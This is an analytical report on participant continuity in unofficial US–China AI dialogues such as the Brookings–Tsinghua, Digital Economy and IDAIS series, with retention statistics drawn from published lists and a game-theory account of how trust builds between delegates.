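# Keeping the same participants across rounds of unofficial AI dialogue

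## What unofficial AI dialogues are and why the same people return

Unofficial AI dialogues are private meetings at which researchers, retired officials, company staff and policy experts from rival states discuss artificial intelligence without negotiating for their governments. They are mainly between Americans and Chinese. The conveners usually keep the discussion off the record, reconvene the group every few months or every year, and publish some agreed text. In September 2026, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) described an informal network of such dialogues at think tanks and universities.

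### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. In Track I, or official talks, governments send people who speak for them and can sign agreements. In Track 1.5, officials meet with outside experts but act in a private capacity. Track II has no government participants.

The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), a conflict-resolution body founded by the US Congress, uses these definitions, and its staff see different uses for the two unofficial kinds. An official in a Track 1.5 meeting can go beyond the government's talking points and try out a half-formed policy on the other side before it enters the formal process. If official talks collapse, the same people still have somewhere to meet. Track II experts generally know their government's position but don't have to defend it. Jennifer Staats of USIP thinks this sometimes makes it easier to get past an impasse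 than with officials listening.

The drawback is that nobody in Track II talks can commit a government to anything. Their ideas have to reach people who can, either through confidential briefings and memos or through public debate, in speeches and opinion articles. Practitioners call this "transfer". Occasionally, Track II talks become official Track I negotiations, as did the talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords.

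The distinction between official and unofficial people is also less clear in practice than in the definitions. A former under secretary of defense leads the American side of one AI dialogue, and the Chinese side includes retired senior colonels. They no longer hold office, but a convener invites them partly because they once did, and because their old colleagues may still talk to them.

A "round" is one meeting in a series, though a convener may count two video sessions held two months apart as a single round.

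### Three series

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security has met more often than the other two series used as examples here. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, convenes it with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, described how it began in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public webinar. In July 2019, her center held a session on AI governance at a peace forum in Beijing. Afterwards, people from Brookings proposed a bilateral dialogue to the center's chair, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped set it up on the Brookings side, said the motive was fear of an arms race between two governments that had little trust and hardly communicated about the technology.

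Colin Kahl, the former under secretary who leads the American delegation, counted 11 rounds by January 2025, or roughly two a year. He announced that the next would be held alongside the Munich Security Conference that February. The group has met in third countries and, during the pandemic, by video. Its best-known product is a glossary of AI terms, which the two institutes published in August 2024.

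The Minderoo Foundation of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest funds the series, and Kahl said the dialogue would not be possible without it. Forrest said the glossary helped bring about the November 2024 agreement in which Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear launch decisions. The Track II group had discussed that principle before the presidents endorsed it, but this does not show that the discussion led to the agreement. As a donor, Forrest also has reasons to see a link.

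Each institute chooses its own delegates, so two small offices, one in Washington and one in Beijing, decide who attends. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists a Chinese team drawn from well beyond the center's own staff. The team includes former researchers from China's National Defense University, a military lawyer, an engineer who studies how people work with computers, and scholars from other universities and state research institutes.

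The US–China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy is slightly older. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York nonprofit, began it in March 2019 at a Washington club with ten participants from each country, and it reached its sixth round in December 2023. Its members are subject experts and company representatives. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, has led the Americans, and Xu Lin, who once worked at China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has led the Chinese. At the end of each round, the two sides write a consensus agreement with recommendations, and the conveners send it to agencies in both governments. This is the most literal form of transfer, but it does not show whether anyone acts on the recommendations.

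This series differs from the Brookings–Tsinghua one in two ways. The American convener has stayed the same, but the Chinese partner has changed. The Guanchao Cyber Forum, part of a Chinese internet security conference, co-hosted both rounds in 2019. The China Institute for Innovation and Development Strategy joined in 2020 and was the only Chinese partner named for 2021, and the China-U.S. Green Fund has been the partner since 2022. The subject has also changed. The first round dealt with data governance, supply chains and the internet of things. The focus shifted to semiconductors and business software in 2021, and artificial intelligence was on the agenda in Sanya in December 2019 and again in Suzhou in December 2023. Someone well suited to one of these agendas may have had little to offer on another.

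Four scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. IDAIS has met five times, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026): in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. The nonprofit Safe AI Forum organises the series and co-hosted the London meeting with an AI governance group at the University of Oxford.

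IDAIS brings together researchers from several countries rather than two national teams, and the participants sign a public statement. In London they spent three days on a statement that called on states to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. It warned that within a year people with little technical skill would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states now have. Much of such a statement's influence comes from who signs it, so the organiser has a reason to invite famous signatories back that the organiser of a closed policy seminar does not have.

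### Official talks at the end of 2026

For most of their existence, these groups had no steady official channel on AI alongside them. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open government talks, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The talks then stalled until President Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, where the two agreed to a new round of intergovernmental talks on AI safety. Few details followed. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes the former American diplomat Jeannette Chu, who defended the talks as being in America's own interest because they give Washington "visibility into where China is going".

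Chinese and US officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September 2026, during trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

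Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments made the talks a standing forum. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology, and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised to discuss risks and benefits, hold another exchange in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

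Since then, the leaders have said more about the dialogue than the officials who would run it. On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (roughly, "when will the first meeting of the China–US AI dialogue take place").

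Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which also convenes the Digital Economy series. He said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list those items, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted on 17 November. As of that date, the governments had not announced a separate day for the exchange, who would staff the incident channel, or how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert.

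Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which mentions no separate session of the AI dialogue. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days earlier, his administration had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The leaders' next chance to take the matter further is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected them to meet again.

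The new channel probably makes the unofficial groups more useful for now. Christopher LaRoche, whose argument EconoTimes summarised, pointed out that the governments lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves an alert, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Agreeing on definitions takes time, and the Brookings–Tsinghua group has already done some of that work. The Chinese foreign ministry has also left room for such groups, at least on paper. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman spoke of continuing exchanges through the official dialogue "and other channels", which he did not name.

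But the official talks grew out of trade negotiations, and a treasury secretary and a vice-premier for the economy led the September exchange. A Track II team that spent years getting to know defence specialists may not know the officials involved in these talks.

### Whom to invite back

Organisers have a limited number of seats at each meeting, so every returning member leaves one fewer for newcomers. Adding seats helps only up to a point, because any two people have less time to talk to each other in a larger meeting.

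People often return without any policy of inviting them back. Some come because it is their job. Xiao attended the first Brookings–Tsinghua round as part of the host institute and was still helping to run the dialogue more than five years later. Founders also tend to stay, and all four founders of IDAIS were at its fifth meeting, in London. Others return because the work is unfinished. The two institutes proposed 64 and 42 terms for their glossary, and at the ninth round, in February 2024, the experts were still discussing the first six. Someone who had argued over those six would be awkward to replace halfway through. By January 2025 Meserole had left Brookings to run the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, yet he said he had taken part in about 11 of the group's conversations.

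Organisers also keep people on purpose. Staats of USIP says one strength of Track II is that it can build trust "between the same group of participants over a period of years", and Kahl praised the "consistent teams" on both sides of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The teams still changed over time. Kahl himself had taken part for only "the past couple of years", and Dong Ting, a fellow at the Tsinghua center, joined through the working group on terminology in September 2023, almost four years after the first round.

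Organisers invite the same people back in the hope that they will come to trust each other enough to speak more frankly than they would to strangers. They also hope that members will come to use key terms in the same sense, so that a new round does not have to start by defining them again.

A group that keeps the same members may run out of new ideas. Its members may also lose their access to government as the officials they know change jobs or as people at home begin to doubt their loyalty.

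Xiao said her dialogue had built understanding and trust among the experts, which is the first gain, but that tension between the two governments had limited its progress. This is weak evidence because she was judging her own project at a public event where its donor also spoke, though her admission that progress was limited makes it somewhat more credible.

The balance between gains and losses depends first on how many people return. In this report, the "core group" is the people who attend all or nearly all rounds over a stated period, and a "closed group" is a dialogue that admits few or no newcomers over several rounds. Published lists of names allow only a rough count of both because they can be incomplete. The Tsinghua center's list of its own team, for example, ends with a note that a few important members prefer not to be identified.

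## Counting who comes back, from published participant lists

Two of the three series publish enough names for an outsider to count who returns. The Digital Economy dialogue lists both delegations at the end of each consensus agreement, and IDAIS publishes the signatories of each statement. Returning participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are harder to count because the Tsinghua center's partial roster covers only the Chinese team.

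### Four measures

For two consecutive rounds, let P be the number of people at the earlier one, N the number at the later one, and R the number who attended both.

- Retention rate = R ÷ P, the share of the earlier round's participants who came again.
- Returning share = R ÷ N, the share of the later round's participants who had been there before.
- Acquainted pairs = (R₁ × R₂) ÷ (N₁ × N₂), where 1 and 2 stand for the two national sides. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible pair of one person from each side. The top counts the pairs in which both people attended the earlier round.

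The size of the core group is the number of people who keep attending over a longer period. A strict count includes only people who attended every round, and a looser one allows a single absence.

The first two measures can differ widely for the same group. All seven Americans at the Digital Economy dialogue's December 2023 meeting in Suzhou had attended the previous round, so their returning share was 100%. But 15 Americans had attended that round, so the retention rate was only 47%. The retention rate is more useful to a convener worried about losing people, while the returning share is a better guide to whether a meeting can pick up where the last one ended.

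Acquainted pairs is the hardest of the three ratios to keep high. It equals one side's returning share multiplied by the other's, so it falls faster than either. If half of each side returns, a quarter of the cross-national pairs met at the previous round. For half the pairs to have met, about 71% of each side must return. If one government's experts all change at once, the ratio drops to zero, even if everyone on the other side returns.

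### The Digital Economy dialogue, rounds 5 to 8

The fifth round met over Zoom, in two sessions in December 2022 and February 2023. National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2023) names 15 American and 13 Chinese participants for it. The later lists come from the National Committee's December 2023 agreement, its October 2024 agreement and its October 2025 agreement. Comparing each list with the one before gives these figures:

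| Round | Americans who had attended the previous round | Chinese who had attended the previous round | Retention rate (American, Chinese) | Acquainted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, Suzhou, December 2023 | 7 of 7 (100%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 47%, 85% | 77 of 91 (85%) |
| 7, Washington, October 2024 | 6 of 11 (55%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 86%, 31% | 24 of 110 (22%) |
| 8, Beijing, October 2025 | 7 of 8 (88%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 64%, 80% | 56 of 128 (44%) |

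The drop at Washington is the most striking result. Ten months after a meeting where most people knew each other, nearly four in five cross-national pairs had not attended the previous round together. Both sides contributed to this. Six of the ten Chinese participants had attended neither of the two earlier rounds. On the American side, only one of the 11 was new by that standard, Yancy Molnar of the insurer Chubb, but four others had attended round 5, skipped Suzhou and come back.

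Those four show a weakness in the measure, which looks back only one round and so counts old acquaintances as strangers. If we count a pair as acquainted when both people attended the same earlier round, going back to the fifth, Washington rises to 40 of 110 pairs (36%) and Beijing to 74 of 128 (58%). These are minimum figures, because other pairs may have met in the first four rounds. On these figures, Washington is still well below Suzhou.

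Nine people attended all four rounds. The Americans were Dennis Blair, Clifford Chiu, Stephen Orlins, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, and the Chinese were Xu Lin, Tu Xinquan, Wang Chunhui and Wen Zhumu. Another two Americans and three Chinese missed only one round, which brings the core group to 14, seven from each country. The nine who attended every round were about a fifth of the 43 people who took part, but made up 32% to 45% of the participants at each round.

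Three of the nine more or less had to attend because of their roles in the dialogue. Blair and Xu lead the delegations, Xu also chairs the Chinese partner organisation, and Orlins is president of the American convener. The steady attendance of the other six, three on each side, was a choice by either the convener or the participants themselves.

The American delegation was nearly closed, though the group as a whole was not. Over rounds 6 to 8, only two Americans appeared who had not been at round 5, compared with 13 Chinese participants. Averaging the two delegations would hide this difference. Americans who attended throughout dealt with a changing Chinese team, while their Chinese counterparts saw mostly the same Americans.

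Four of the six Chinese newcomers in Washington, though, came from institutions that had sent someone else to Suzhou: Peking University, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the China Semiconductor Industry Association and the China Electronics Chamber of Commerce. An institution can give a new participant files and a briefing but not a predecessor's acquaintance with the other participants, so it makes sense to count people first. But the 40% return rate doesn't mean that all the newcomers arrived knowing nothing about the Suzhou meeting.

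A participant can also change employers between rounds. Jimmy Goodrich represented the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, at round 5 and had moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute, by the Washington round. Goodrich still counts as the same participant, which is right for tracking personal trust but may be wrong for tracking access to the chip industry.

Travel probably explains part of the pattern. The visiting delegation was smaller at Suzhou, Beijing and, by one person, Washington. Eight Americans from the online round did not go to Suzhou. Four of them returned when the dialogue came to Washington, and only one of those four went on to Beijing. Three Chinese members likewise missed Washington and came back when the meeting returned to China.

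The agreements suggest why some people might stay at home. At Suzhou the American team called on China to stop detaining foreign businesspeople and barring them from leaving the country. All eight absent Americans worked for companies, consultancies or industry associations. But four of the seven who went did too, so fear of detention can't be the whole explanation. In 2025 both teams asked Washington to consider easing conference visas for Chinese scholars in semiconductors and AI, which suggests that some Chinese experts may have had trouble travelling to the United States.

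Still, travel does not explain most of the turnover among Chinese participants. Of the 13 who attended in Suzhou, nine did not attend in Washington, and six of those nine were also absent from Beijing, which required no travel abroad. The agenda may have mattered more. The Washington meeting added electric and self-driving vehicles, and the Beijing meeting added 5G and 6G networks. Three of the five people who first appeared in Beijing hold posts in AI policy or governance.

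The 85% at Suzhou should also be treated with some caution, because it measures acquaintance made in video sessions. The American group in Round 5 was unusually large, perhaps because nobody had to fly. A single list covers two sessions held eight weeks apart, so there is no way to tell whether a given pair was ever on the same call.

### IDAIS signatories

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories for the Oxford meeting. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a copy of the IDAIS website on another host, has the same 19 names, along with lists for Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Oxford match gives some confidence in the copy, but there is no comparable check for the Shanghai list, so figures based on it are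 provisional.

IDAIS has no national delegations, but its signatories can be sorted roughly into two sides by whether they work at a Chinese institution. This ignores nationality, so a doctoral student in Zurich and an official from Singapore both go in the "elsewhere" column.

| Statement | All who had signed the previous one | At Chinese institutions | Elsewhere | Acquainted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
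| Beijing, March 2024 | 11 of 24 (46%) | 4 of 13 (31%) | 7 of 11 (64%) | 28 of 143 (20%) |
| Venice, September 2024 | 15 of 31 (48%) | 7 of 11 (64%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 56 of 220 (25%) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 18 of 32 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 13 of 17 (76%) | 65 of 255 (25%) |

IDAIS kept 58%, 63% and 58% of its signatories from one list to the next. It also added so many people that about half the people on each later list were either new or returning after an absence.

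The share of acquainted pairs stayed at a quarter or less even when more than half of the signatories were returning. At Shanghai, most signatories from outside China were returning but most from Chinese institutions were not, which limited the number of acquainted pairs across the two sides. The eighteen returning signatories would have formed more such pairs if they had been split more evenly.

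The host city clearly affected who joined. In both Chinese cities the newcomers were mainly from Chinese institutions, while in Venice they were mainly from institutions outside China. Local people cost less to invite, and partner organisations tend to bring their own staff. The president of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, signed there but at no other meeting up to Shanghai. Two of the newcomers at Shanghai came from the two local partners, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Digital Economy dialogue shows the same tendency in Suzhou and Beijing, but not in Washington, where the visiting Chinese team changed more than the American one. Rotating the venue therefore brings in some new participants without the convener planning it, though mostly people who live near the meeting.

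Six people signed all four statements. Four are academics: Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance. The other two, Fynn Heide and Adam Gleave, helped organise the series. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page from Gleave's research nonprofit FAR.AI, Heide and Conor McGurk worked on the first dialogue and later founded the Safe AI Forum, which FAR.AI housed until the second half of 2024.

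Counting organisers makes the series look more stable than it is, because they return as part of their job. By Shanghai, the list included two more Safe AI Forum staff as well as Heide and Gleave. Without organisers, the returning share would be 41% at Beijing and 50% at both Venice and Shanghai. The apparent rise between the last two meetings comes largely from two staff members who first signed in Venice and signed again ten months later.

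The sources also disagree about some of the names. Two people are counted as Venice signatories in another listing of the series but are missing from the International Dialogues on AI Safety list: Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the four founders, and Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley. Zhang was certainly in Venice. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), names him as a convener, and a photo caption in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places him at the venue. He may not have signed, but if he did, seven people signed all four statements instead of six. It is also unclear whether McGurk signed at Oxford, because one listing includes him as a signatory but he is not among the 19 names from 2023.

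Adding Zhang and Song to Venice raises that meeting's returning share from 48% to 52%. The change is larger for Shanghai in the measure that matters most, the number of acquainted pairs. Zhang becomes a returning signatory on the Chinese side there and forms a pair with each of the 13 returning people on the other side, which raises the total from 65 to 78 out of 255, or from 25% to 31%. So a difference of a few percentage points between two rounds means little until someone has checked the names against a second source.

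One doctoral student appears as Xin Chen on some IDAIS lists and Chen Xin on another, and Wang Zhongyuan's name also changes order. A program that compared the lists as plain text would record departures and arrivals that never happened.

Press accounts are too imprecise to fill these gaps. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* says that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed the Shanghai statement with "over 20" experts, which is compatible with the 31 other names on the list but less exact. Gardels places the first meeting at Bletchley Park, but it took place at Ditchley Park.

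For the fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, there is firm evidence only for the four founders. Tsinghua University names all four as signatories, as does Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) (roughly, "preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society"), which also gives the full statement. Yao, Bengio and Russell have therefore signed all five statements, and Zhang at least four. Four names are not enough to calculate a retention rate for the full meeting.

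### People who sit in more than one series

None of the 43 people listed for rounds 5 to 8 of the Digital Economy dialogue are among the 58 who signed the first four IDAIS statements. The dialogue participants are largely trade, chip and data specialists, while the IDAIS signatories are mostly AI researchers and governance scholars.

The dialogues are connected through Tsinghua University instead. Xiao Qian, who has helped to run the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue since its first round, joined the Digital Economy dialogue in Beijing in 2025. Xiao was new to that dialogue but had already been meeting American experts on AI for six years, possibly longer than anyone else on the Chinese side.

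Fu Ying and Xue Lan both signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements of IDAIS. Fu, a former vice foreign minister, chaired the Tsinghua center when Brookings proposed its dialogue in 2019. Xue directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Xiao is vice dean of that institute, and its vice president, Liang Zheng, also joined the Digital Economy dialogue in Beijing. The institute therefore had members in both series, but none of them attended both.

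Similar links exist outside China. Robert Trager, whose Oxford governance group co-hosted the London meeting, signed three IDAIS statements. He and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum have contributed to the Singapore Consensus, an international list of research priorities for AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) is a new edition of that list, published in July 2026. Yao, Russell and Zhang have contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio chairs.

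Participants also come into contact by writing together. In May 2024, the University of Oxford (2024) announced a paper in *Science* whose co-authors included Bengio, Yao, Russell, Hinton, Hadfield, Song, Xue, Zhang and the political scientist Gao Qiqi. Gao first signed an IDAIS statement at Shanghai, more than a year later, and so counts as a newcomer there despite having already shared a byline with seven other people on the Shanghai list. On a paper with many authors, they may have worked together closely or done little more than exchange drafts.

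All of this means that the acquainted-pairs figures understate how many participants know each other, and that two dialogues can both look open to newcomers while drawing on the same few repeat participants. An organiser who wants people with no stake in existing conversations has to check the lists of other series as well.

### Signing, attending and taking part

Even a complete and accurate list of signatories is limited evidence of how much contact each person had with the group. According to International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was a prominent attendee at its Shanghai meeting, but Zhou is not among the signatories. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, is on the Venice list, but she joined with other policy figures on the second day, after the scientists had drafted the statement. Someone counting signatures would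 conclude that Robinson had more contact with the group than Zhou, without evidence that she did.

Participant lists also don't show who spoke. The Beijing round of the Digital Economy dialogue had 24 participants and 128 cross-national pairs, and many of those pairs probably exchanged no more than a greeting. The measure counts two people who argued over a clause for an afternoon the same as two who sat at opposite ends of the table.

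The most serious gap in the participant lists is that they don't show who was invited. A person may be missing because the convener dropped them, they declined, an employer or government refused permission, or they were ill that week. The retention rate is the same in each case, but an organiser would draw a different lesson from each. When only four of the 13 Chinese participants from Suzhou came to Washington, the Chinese partner may have decided to change its team, or it may have tried to keep the team and failed. Only the conveners' records of whom they invited and who declined could show which happened.

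## How repeated meetings build trust between individuals

Two people who meet again have a chance to find out whether they can rely on each other. The participant lists show how often people in the Digital Economy dialogue and IDAIS had that chance. Whether they came to trust each other depends on what they told each other at one round and what each did with that information before the next.

### From small disclosures to frank talk

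The argument for keeping a group together is that its members build trust by taking small risks with one another. At a first meeting, a delegate might go slightly beyond their government's public position, perhaps by admitting that experts at home disagree about how far a commander should rely on an AI system's advice. A leak would be embarrassing but probably wouldn't end the delegate's career. The listener may then share something similarly sensitive.

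Between rounds, a participant who made a sensitive remark can check whether it appears in a newspaper or in the listener's next article. If it doesn't, the speaker has some reason to trust the listener, but the listener benefits from that trust only by returning for another round. The evidence is imperfect, because the listener may have kept quiet only because the remark wasn't interesting. The speaker also can't tell whether the listener passed it privately to a government, though most Track II participants expect some of that. The usual rules don't forbid all such reporting. *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (Saunders, Diamond and colleagues, 2000), a guide for policymakers, says that participants may not quote one another outside the room, and that they may discuss the substance in public only if everyone agrees.

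A longer series also lets people check each other's predictions. Suppose a Chinese delegate predicts in spring that a ministry will publish a rule by the end of the year, and an American predicts that an export control will survive the next election. A round or two later, the others know who was right. A good record is evidence that the person understands their own government. Discretion alone doesn't show that, since an honest and discreet person can still be badly informed.

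When people have both kinds of evidence, they can risk saying more. They might explain where their own side is divided, what it would never accept, or which of its public positions nobody defends in private.

Each step is plausible, but the whole sequence is closer to a hypothesis than a finding. Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023) reviewed the research for USIP in *Track 2 Dialogues* and concluded that scholars don't know how dialogue builds trust between individuals. They cite Anna Ohanyan and John Lewis, who documented an increase in trust after a dialogue between Georgians and Abkhaz, but researchers know very little about why trust increased.

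In the 1970s, Herbert Kelman, a Harvard professor, started bringing politically influential Israelis and Palestinians together in private workshops. For the first two decades, participants spent much of their time testing whether the other side genuinely wanted peace. At one workshop in the early 1980s, this testing took about a day, so people don't always need a second meeting to establish a minimum of trust.

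Some trust also develops outside the formal sessions. Joseph Montville, who helped arrange a 1991 workshop for Northern Irish politicians in Des Moines, Iowa, thinks trust grew mostly in a hotel suite where Protestants and Catholics talked into the early hours. Rounds held by video, like the fifth of the Digital Economy dialogue, have no equivalent setting for informal talk.

### Trusting a person and trusting a government

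Personal trust between delegates mainly improves the information that passes between the two sides. An American who trusts a Chinese colleague has better reason to believe the colleague's account of what the Chinese government wants, and to believe the colleague who admits to not knowing. A government may still break an agreement even if its delegate is discreet, honest and well informed.

Kelman's participants dealt with the two kinds of trust in order. Once they believed that the people opposite were sincere, they began to ask whom those people represented. At the workshop in the early 1980s, the Palestinians insisted that any solution had to recognise the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). The next day they remarked that agreement would be easy with non-Zionist Israelis like the ones in the room. The Israelis answered that they were loyal Zionists and that they sought peace as part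 of their Zionism. These exchanges may have made the two groups less comfortable, but they made the meeting more useful because each side learned that people in the other's mainstream wanted a settlement. Hearing this from people outside the mainstream would have meant little.

Kelman later called this "working trust" in *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*, meaning a pragmatic trust in the other side's interest in achieving and maintaining peace. It can grow alongside the old attitudes without replacing them, so a change in circumstances can bring the old distrust back in full. Personal trust may develop later, as the two societies reconcile. Kelman was writing about whole peoples after a violent conflict, but the distinction also applies to an AI dialogue, where a delegate may believe that the other government wants to avoid an accident while believing little else it says.

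Harold Saunders, the American diplomat who wrote most of the guide for policymakers, put more weight on personal trust. He believed that peace requires a human trust that governments can hardly achieve (Princeton University, 2001). He argued that the Egyptian–Israeli treaty became possible only once Israelis were personally convinced that President Sadat wanted peace. But Sadat also had the authority to commit his government, which no Track II participant has.

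### How likely the next meeting has to be

Game theory offers a way to estimate how much continuity this kind of cooperation needs. Suppose two people each choose, at every meeting, whether to respect the other's confidences or exploit them. There are four possible payoffs to one of them:

- T, the temptation: this person exploits the other's openness while the other stays discreet.
- R, the reward: both stay discreet.
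- P, the punishment: both exploit each other, so neither gains from openness.
- S, the worst result: this person stays discreet while the other exploits it.

The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. (R and P are payoffs here, not the headcounts in the retention formulas.) If the two people will never meet again, each gets a higher payoff by exploiting the other, whatever the other does. That changes if they will probably meet again and each keeps confidences until the other breaks one, then never cooperates with that person again.

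Let w be the chance, after each meeting, that the pair will meet again. Someone who always cooperates expects R + wR + w²R + …, which adds up to R/(1−w). Someone who betrays the other now gets T once and P at every later meeting, or T + wP/(1−w) in total. Cooperation is at least as good when

w ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The top of the fraction is the one-time gain from betrayal (T − R), and the bottom is the difference between the payoff from a successful betrayal and the payoff from the mutual guardedness that follows it (T − P). With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

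Two people meet again only if both return. If each returns with probability 3/4, independently of the other, they meet again with probability 9/16, or about 0.56. Cooperating is then worth about 6.9 and betraying about 6.3. If each returns with probability 2/3, the probability of meeting again falls to 4/9, or about 0.44, and betraying becomes the better choice, worth 5.8 compared with 5.4 for cooperating. A fairly small drop in individual attendance can therefore remove the incentive to cooperate. With these payoffs, each person has to return at least about 71% of the time for cooperation to be worthwhile.

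The Digital Economy dialogue often fell short of that. Multiplying the two sides' retention rates gives the chance that an American and a Chinese participant, picked at random from one round, both came to the next. That chance was 39% from the fifth round to the sixth, 26% from the sixth to the seventh and 51% from the seventh to the eighth. Only the last is above the threshold in the example, and only slightly. But these are averages, and pairs differed widely. The two delegation leaders could reasonably expect to see each other again, while a newcomer had little reason to expect to see anyone outside the core group again.

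The payoffs in the example are arbitrary, but changing them shows that a group needs more continuity when the subject is more sensitive, which helps explain why people start with small disclosures. If betrayal brings little, say T = 3.5, the threshold falls to 0.2, so even people who will probably not meet again have reason to be discreet. If the information is valuable enough to make T = 9, the threshold rises to 0.75, and each person would have to return about 87% of the time.

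The model leaves out several things that would make cooperation easier. One is that a delegate's reputation can pass to a successor. When Peking University sent a new person to the Washington round, that person may have inherited some of the predecessor's credit or blame. A delegate who expects this and cares about the institution has a reason to behave well even in a last meeting. Participants also talk to each other, so someone who betrays one colleague may lose the whole group's confidence. Those who write papers together or meet in another dialogue have further chances to reward or punish each other.

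Other conditions that the model omits make trust harder to build. In the model, each person sees what the other did, but a delegate may never discover that a counterpart leaked something to the other government. A delegate may also be under orders to report everything. And if everyone knows that the funding ends after the next round, the prospect of later meetings no longer restrains anyone.

The two sides' attendance may not be independent either. If each person has a 3/4 chance of attending and both miss only cancelled meetings, they have a 75% chance of meeting again. If people tend to skip meetings held abroad, as some did in the Digital Economy dialogue, the two sides are absent at different times and the chance could be as low as 50%.

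Passing the threshold also doesn't mean that cooperation will begin. If two people are both guarded, neither has a reason to change while the other stays that way, however often they meet, so someone has to take the first small risk.

### The Israeli–Palestinian continuing workshop

Until 1990, all of Kelman's workshops were separate events. That year, Kelman and Nadim Rouhana began their first continuing workshop, in which the same group of Israelis and Palestinians met periodically over three years. The Israelis included members of parliament, a former ambassador and a future cabinet minister. The Palestinians would come only if the PLO explicitly approved and one of its members took part. Israeli law then forbade meetings with PLO representatives. The meetings were confidential but not secret, and the participants had to obtain their own political clearance and report back to policymakers.

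Rouhana explains in the chapter *Interactive Conflict Resolution* that the one-off workshops aimed to help each side understand the other's political needs and constraints. The new format, the continuing workshop, was more ambitious. Its participants were supposed to produce new ideas together and take them to leaders and the public. Between meetings they could try an idea on colleagues at home and bring the objections back to the same people, which isn't possible in a single weekend.

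The Harvard Crimson reported in October 1993 that Kelman's group had been together for three years and was discussing Israeli settlements, Palestinian refugees and Jerusalem. These were among the hardest subjects in the conflict, and Kelman thought they might become contentious a couple of years later. A new group would probably have needed time before it could discuss them productively, though a group chosen for that purpose might not have.

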